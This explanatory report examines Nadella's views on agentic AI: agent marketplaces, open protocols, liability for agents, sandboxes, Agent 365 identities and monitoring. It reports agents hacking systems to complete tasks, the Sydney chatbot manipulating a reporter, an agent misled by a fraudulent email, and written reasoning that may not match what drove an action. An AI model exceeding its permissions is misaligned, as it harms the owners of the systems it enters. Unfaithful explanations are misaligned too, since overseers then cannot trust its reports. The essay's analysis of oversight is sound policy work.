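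The experiments used invented customers and invented businesses, which were Mexican restaurants and building contractors. In one example, a customer wants a restaurant that serves agua fresca and empanadas and has free parking. At first, her agent has no information about which restaurants qualify or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents have none about her budget or tastes. Each agent can take five kinds of action: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. The researchers could therefore follow a purchase from the first search to the payment and compare the result with the best one available to the customer.

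With ideal search, the leading models came close to the best possible welfare, which is roughly the total benefit customers get from their purchases. Their results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. In the Queenstown example, an agent would choose the hotel whose server replied first, even if another hotel was better.

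These findings are a particular problem for the open agentic web, which is meant to give agents more businesses to choose from. Agents' tendency to take the first offer also gives sellers a bad incentive. Once hotels learn of it, they will spend money on faster replies before better rooms.

The experiment has limits as a guide to late 2026. Bansal and colleagues published it in October 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Its invented restaurants also lacked the reputations and regular customers that help real buyers. Changing the market's rules could probably fix some of the problems. For example, a marketplace could collect proposals for a minute and then pass them on together in random order, so that a fast reply would gain no advantage. But whoever ran such a marketplace and set its rules would be the kind of aggregator Nadella hoped to weaken.

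### From shared protocols to a "frontier ecosystem"

MCP has done best of the three technologies. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main rivals, adopted it in 2025. That December, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which also hosts A2A, so no single AI company now owns either protocol. Microsoft uses MCP to give agents access to some of its most valuable data. Nadella told Stratechery in June 2026 that agents could now use it to reach Work IQ, the store of company information beneath Microsoft 365. Usage-based charges will apply there too, since an open protocol sets only the form of the request and the owner of the data sets the price.

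NLWeb has not become the standard for agents that HTML is for web pages. In May 2026 Google (2026) gave developers a first look at WebMCP, another proposed open standard, which lets a site offer its forms and functions as tools to an agent in the browser. The two could coexist, since NLWeb answers questions and WebMCP helps an agent act on a page. But a year after the Build keynote, site owners still couldn't be sure which standard to support for agents, whereas in 1996 they knew to write their pages in HTML.

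Nadella's emphasis had shifted by then. In 2025 he wanted to loosen the hold of aggregators, but in 2026 he warned that a few AI models could absorb the value of whole industries. CEOInterviews' *Satya Nadella on AI ecosystem* quotes him asking developers at Build that June how they would "participate fully in this frontier intelligence ecosystem". He told Stratechery that two frontier models would be enough if there were only going to be two firms in the world, but he expected at least as many firms as there are today, and each would need some intelligence of its own.

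He called his remedy a "hill-climbing machine". A company writes private tests of what good work looks like in its business, such as a sound loan decision or a well-planned delivery route. It then has models attempt the work, scores the results and trains a model on the attempts, so that performance improves step by step. The company updates the tests as it finds new failures. Because it owns the tests, it can try another supplier's model on them and switch if that model does better. Nadella thought these tests might be the most important intellectual property a firm creates.

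Shared protocols don't deal with this danger, and they may add to it. An MCP server makes it easy to replace one model with another, but it also makes it easy for a powerful outside model to do a company's work, and the fees go to the model's maker. Nadella's private tests are a sensible response because they keep some of the learning inside the company.

They also bring the firm closer to Microsoft. At the same conference Microsoft released seven models of its own, and Nadella confirmed to Stratechery that only those allowed the deepest customisation. He defended selling agents, security and monitoring as a bundle, saying customers would otherwise have to chase "five different things". *Microsoft Build 2026*, a review by the research firm Forrester, described the conference's message as "decidedly full-stack".

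Customers still have choices, because Nadella also promised that they could tune an open model elsewhere and use it in Copilot. But a year after he had argued against vertically integrated stacks, Microsoft was offering a fairly complete one. A customer that leaves can take its tests along, but if it can't also take the model it has spent two years training, it will have to start training again with another supplier.

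## Who oversees the agents and who answers for their actions?

A company that owns its tests and chooses its models may still not know who is answerable when an agent does something wrong. In February 2025, Patel reminded Nadella that he had written of "birthing a new species" in his 2017 book, and asked whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive. Nadella said people had to be able to trust AI before anyone called it a species, and he thought the biggest limit on its power would be how legal systems adapted to it.

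### Authority on loan

Nadella's argument starts from existing law, under which people, but not their tools, can own property, have rights and be liable for harm. An AI system can't pay damages, so he held that nobody can deploy a powerful one today unless a human indemnifies it by promising to cover the losses it causes. He concluded that even the most powerful AI works with "some delegated authority from some human", who stays answerable for the results.

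Nadella then applied this to an AI takeoff, in which systems improve so fast that people lose control of them. He granted that a takeoff might be a real problem, but he expected the problem to reach the courts first. He said no society would let a person escape blame by saying "AI did that."

Courts have started to reject that excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and made the airline pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The case was easy because the passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

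But the claim that nobody can deploy an AI without a human's indemnity is too strong. Anyone who downloaded OpenClaw in early 2026 could give an agent access to an email account, and no one had to promise to cover its mistakes. Whoever started the agent might later have to pay for the damage, but this deters only people who expect victims to find them and who have something to lose.

Nadella also didn't specify which human he meant. An employee gives the instruction, an administrator grants the permissions, and one or more companies supply the model and the software around it. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, settles part of this. An employer generally answers for what its staff do within their authority, and someone who exceeds that authority may be personally liable. An AI agent that exceeds its authority has no money and isn't a legal person, so the loss falls on somebody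 who never approved the act. "Delegated authority" describes an agent well when it does what its user wanted, but is less helpful in the cases that end up in court, where the agent did something else.

Patel objected that the world has many legal systems, and that a takeoff could happen in a country more permissive than America. Nadella replied that there would be rogue actors, as there are cybercriminals and rogue states now, but that the world doesn't tolerate them and they face consequences.

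This reply applies better to an outlaw than to a country with lax rules. A government that wanted investment could lawfully exempt AI companies from paying for their agents' mistakes, much as some countries attract shipowners with lighter regulation. Large markets would still have some leverage over those companies, which have to obey the law wherever they sell. But they have no such leverage over a system that causes harm from abroad and sells nothing.

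### Harm that nobody can trace or repay

Liability takes effect after harm occurs, so it can prevent harm only when the prospect of paying damages makes people careful. This deterrent works only if victims can find out what happened and defendants have enough money to pay.

Microsoft's work in India shows how difficult it can be to trace responsibility. Outlook India's *From E-Shram To Copilot* describes the company's plan to add AI to two government platforms, e-Shram and the National Career Service, partly to match workers with jobs. The platforms reach more than 310 million informal workers. Suppose the software misreads a bricklayer's work history and ranks him below equally good candidates. He never hears about the job he missed, so he doesn't know to complain. He also didn't delegate anything to anyone, so the idea of authority on loan gives him no obvious person to approach.

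A company can't pay for harms that exceed its assets. Suppose a firm has $100 billion in assets and a 1-in-10,000 chance that its system does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $10 million. If it considers only its own losses, it will spend no more than $10 million to prevent $1 billion in expected damage. A takeoff is the extreme case, since it might leave no working court in which to sue. Nadella's argument is therefore least convincing for a takeoff, the danger he used it to address, and most convincing for the ordinary mistakes of office agents.

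He relied on alignment as well as the courts. In the same answer, he said that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, had to work and be "verifiable in some way". Verification would come before deployment, so it could prevent harms that no one could compensate for. But he didn't say what would count as verification. Testers can observe how a system behaves in the situations they think of, but an agent that works for weeks will encounter situations they didn't think of.

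### Sandboxes, permissions and monitoring

Patel recalled Sydney, the Bing chatbot Microsoft released in 2023, which had tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. He asked what Microsoft planned to do when systems with similar faults could act for weeks, perhaps in coordinated swarms. Nadella wanted to set aside computing power for alignment research and to run agents in an environment where people could monitor them. He compared this with cybersecurity, where a company keeps watching its software for attacks after release. He added that Microsoft had to accept "our own liability" and so preferred to deploy agents where it could govern the scope and scale of what they did.

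Patel then asked what minimum assurance Nadella would want before letting an agent run a Fortune 500 company. Nadella suggested one threshold at physical embodiment, when AI controls a machine such as a robot. For software, he wanted limited permissions and a guarantee that the agent would stay in its sandbox, a closed environment that isolates a program from other systems. Patel pointed out that agents already search the web, which takes them outside the sandbox. Nadella then turned to what the agent does with the results. If it writes code to work out an answer, that code can run once and disappear, or the agent can release it into the world. He thought developers could control such actions even if the agent could read the web freely.

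Each of these safeguards covers gaps in the others. A company might let an agent read invoices but not payroll records, and pay bills of up to $5,000. The sandbox stops the agent's own code from getting around those permissions. Both safeguards would still let the agent pay a $4,000 bill twice, because each payment is under the limit, so the company would have to rely on monitoring to notice.

None of this determines when a person should step in. In India in December 2025, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, asked Nadella about putting humans back at the centre of AI. He answered that bringing people into the loop was "more of a design issue than a tech issue", Outlook India reports. He is right in the sense that a designer can put an approval button before each payment without a technical breakthrough. But an approval step works only if the reviewer has time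 to use it, and Nadella's own experience shows how scarce that time can be. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella says AI agents deserve real "identities"* reports that six months later he described using 100 coding agents through a chat interface and complained that the "cognitive load" of managing them was "so high". A better interface might let him manage more agents, but he would still have to understand their work to judge it.

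### An account for every agent

According to the same article, he said on Reid Hoffman's *Possible* podcast that companies should treat agents like employees. He said agents need "identities", along with sandboxes and policies to govern them. Companies don't put employees in sandboxes, so he evidently trusts agents less than the comparison suggests.

Microsoft had begun to build such identities in May 2025 with Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own account in the company's directory. When an agent uses its user's login, the logs record its actions under the user's name, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the user or the agent deleted a file. An administrator who wants to block the agent may also have to lock out the user. With a separate account, the logs can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, and the administrator can set rules for when the agent may sign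 in, assess whether its behaviour looks risky, and revoke its access while the user keeps working.

Agent 365 brings these accounts together. Microsoft introduced it at the Ignite conference in November 2025 to help organisations "see, control, and secure" their agents (Microsoft, 2026, Ignite guide), and launched it in May 2026. Its registry lists each agent with its owner, origin and tools. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how customers can connect other companies' platforms, including those of Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, so that agents built there appear in the registry and automatically receive an Entra identity. On platforms that support it, administrators can also see what someone asked an agent to do, what it did, which models, tools or other agents it called, and whether it succeeded.

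The comparison with employees fails when something goes wrong. An employee who misuses company money may lose her job or face a lawsuit, and knowing this influences how she behaves. Suspending an agent's account stops the agent, but the agent loses nothing. Investigators can therefore use an agent's identity to find the people who might be answerable, such as its registered owner, but it is still up to those people to be careful.

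### Fifty million agents and a "ledger"

In November 2026, news reports credited Microsoft with 50 million agents, a figure that came from Microsoft itself. Nadella told investors on 28 October that the registry held more than 50 million agents, over 30% more than in the previous quarter, and he repeated the figure at Ignite on 17 November. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (Duprey, 2026) quotes both statements. Microsoft's post on the day of the conference describes these as agents that organisations "have registered" since May.

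A registered agent may not be doing much. A connected platform sends its agents to the registry without any change to their code, so a forgotten demonstration agent may count as much as one that pays invoices every night. Nadella also told investors that customers had used Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, to audit more than 7.6 billion agent activities. That is about 150 per registered agent, or roughly one a day since the launch in May. The average is rough, since some customers may not use Purview and a few busy agents could account for most of the activity.

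Duprey uses "ledger" to mean Agent 365 Business Analytics, a tool that Nadella announced at Ignite. It matches AI activity to more than 6,000 business uses and compares spending with time saved, productivity gains and estimated financial value, which helps a finance director decide whether an agent is worth its cost. The article's summary suggests the ledger could determine "who gets the blame, or the bill", but it isn't a record of what agents did. Anyone assigning blame needs the activity records in Agent 365 and the audits in Purview.

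### One wrong payment

Suppose a company owes a supplier $400,000, and a clerk tells an agent to pay the invoice. The agent finds a recent email in which a fraudster, posing as the supplier, gives new bank details, and it sends the money to that account.

If the agent runs on a platform that keeps full activity records, they show which agent made the payment, who owns it, what the clerk asked for and which tools the agent used. The clerk can use them to show that she named the right invoice and never supplied the account number. Security staff can suspend the agent and search for other payments to the same account. The platform also records whether each action succeeded, and this payment would probably count as a success because the bank accepted the transfer.

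The records don't establish why the agent trusted the email. A model can produce a written explanation, but it may not match the process that led to the payment. The records also don't establish who was careless. The administrator might have allowed the agent to pay any sum to a new account, a manager might have removed an approval step to save time, or the supplier might have sold an agent that was too easy to fool. A court would have to decide what each of them should reasonably have done, and it couldn't determine that from a list of tool calls.

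The company bears the loss first. It generally still owes the supplier, because paying a stranger doesn't settle the debt, and employers usually absorb the cost of a clerk's honest mistake. If Microsoft supplied the agent, how much the company can recover depends largely on their contract. Business software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer paying $50,000 a year could recover at most an eighth of its loss.

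Microsoft has offered more protection against copyright claims. In September 2023 it promised to defend business customers if third parties sued them for infringement over Copilot's output, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement, provided they had used the product's built-in filters. That promise doesn't cover a misdirected payment. Nadella's remark about "our own liability" would be more convincing if Microsoft made a comparable promise for agents, for example to cover losses when the customer had kept the recommended approval steps on.

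Such a promise could be expensive, because fraudsters would keep inventing new emails and some customers would grow careless. It would also offset the incentive that usage-based pricing gives Microsoft to limit approval steps. If Microsoft had to repay the $400,000, it would want the agent to wait while the clerk phoned the supplier on a number she already had.

### When the monitor misses something

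By September 2026, agents had hacked into systems to complete their tasks, and several leading AI laboratories had announced slowdowns. Nadella responded in an interview with the *All-In* podcast, reported in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026). He considered it common sense that AI must serve people and remain fully under their control. In his view, an agent that hacks a system to finish its work has a defect, and its developer should stop and fix the bug, as a database maker would if its product were losing data. He recommended continuous monitoring that others can audit and testing by independent third parties.

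This standard is stricter than it may sound, because a laboratory that followed it would halt profitable work while its competitors carried on. But the comparison with databases makes the repair look too easy. Database engineers can usually reproduce a fault, find the code responsible and confirm that their change removed it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and further training may make a fault rarer without showing that it is gone. Nadella acknowledged part of this in the same interview, calling AI an experimental science whose workings people don't yet fully understand.

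He also said that much of today's AI is too much of a black box, and that business customers want to see a model's complete chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. He made the same black-box complaint about news feeds in 2023, when he offered the copilot as the alternative. A user could judge a copilot's draft without knowing how the model had produced it, but when an agent works unattended, its written reasoning may be the best warning anyone gets before it acts.

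People can't read much of that reasoning. At ten seconds each, the 7.6 billion activities that Purview has audited would take one person about 2,400 years to read, so software has to do nearly all the checking and pass suspicious cases to a person. That checking may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

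Companies that can't count on the monitor will depend more on limits that work without anyone interpreting the agent's behaviour. A rule that holds every payment to a new account would have stopped the $400,000 transfer, whatever the agent's reasoning looked like. It would also delay the first payment to every honest supplier, and a clerk would have to check each one.
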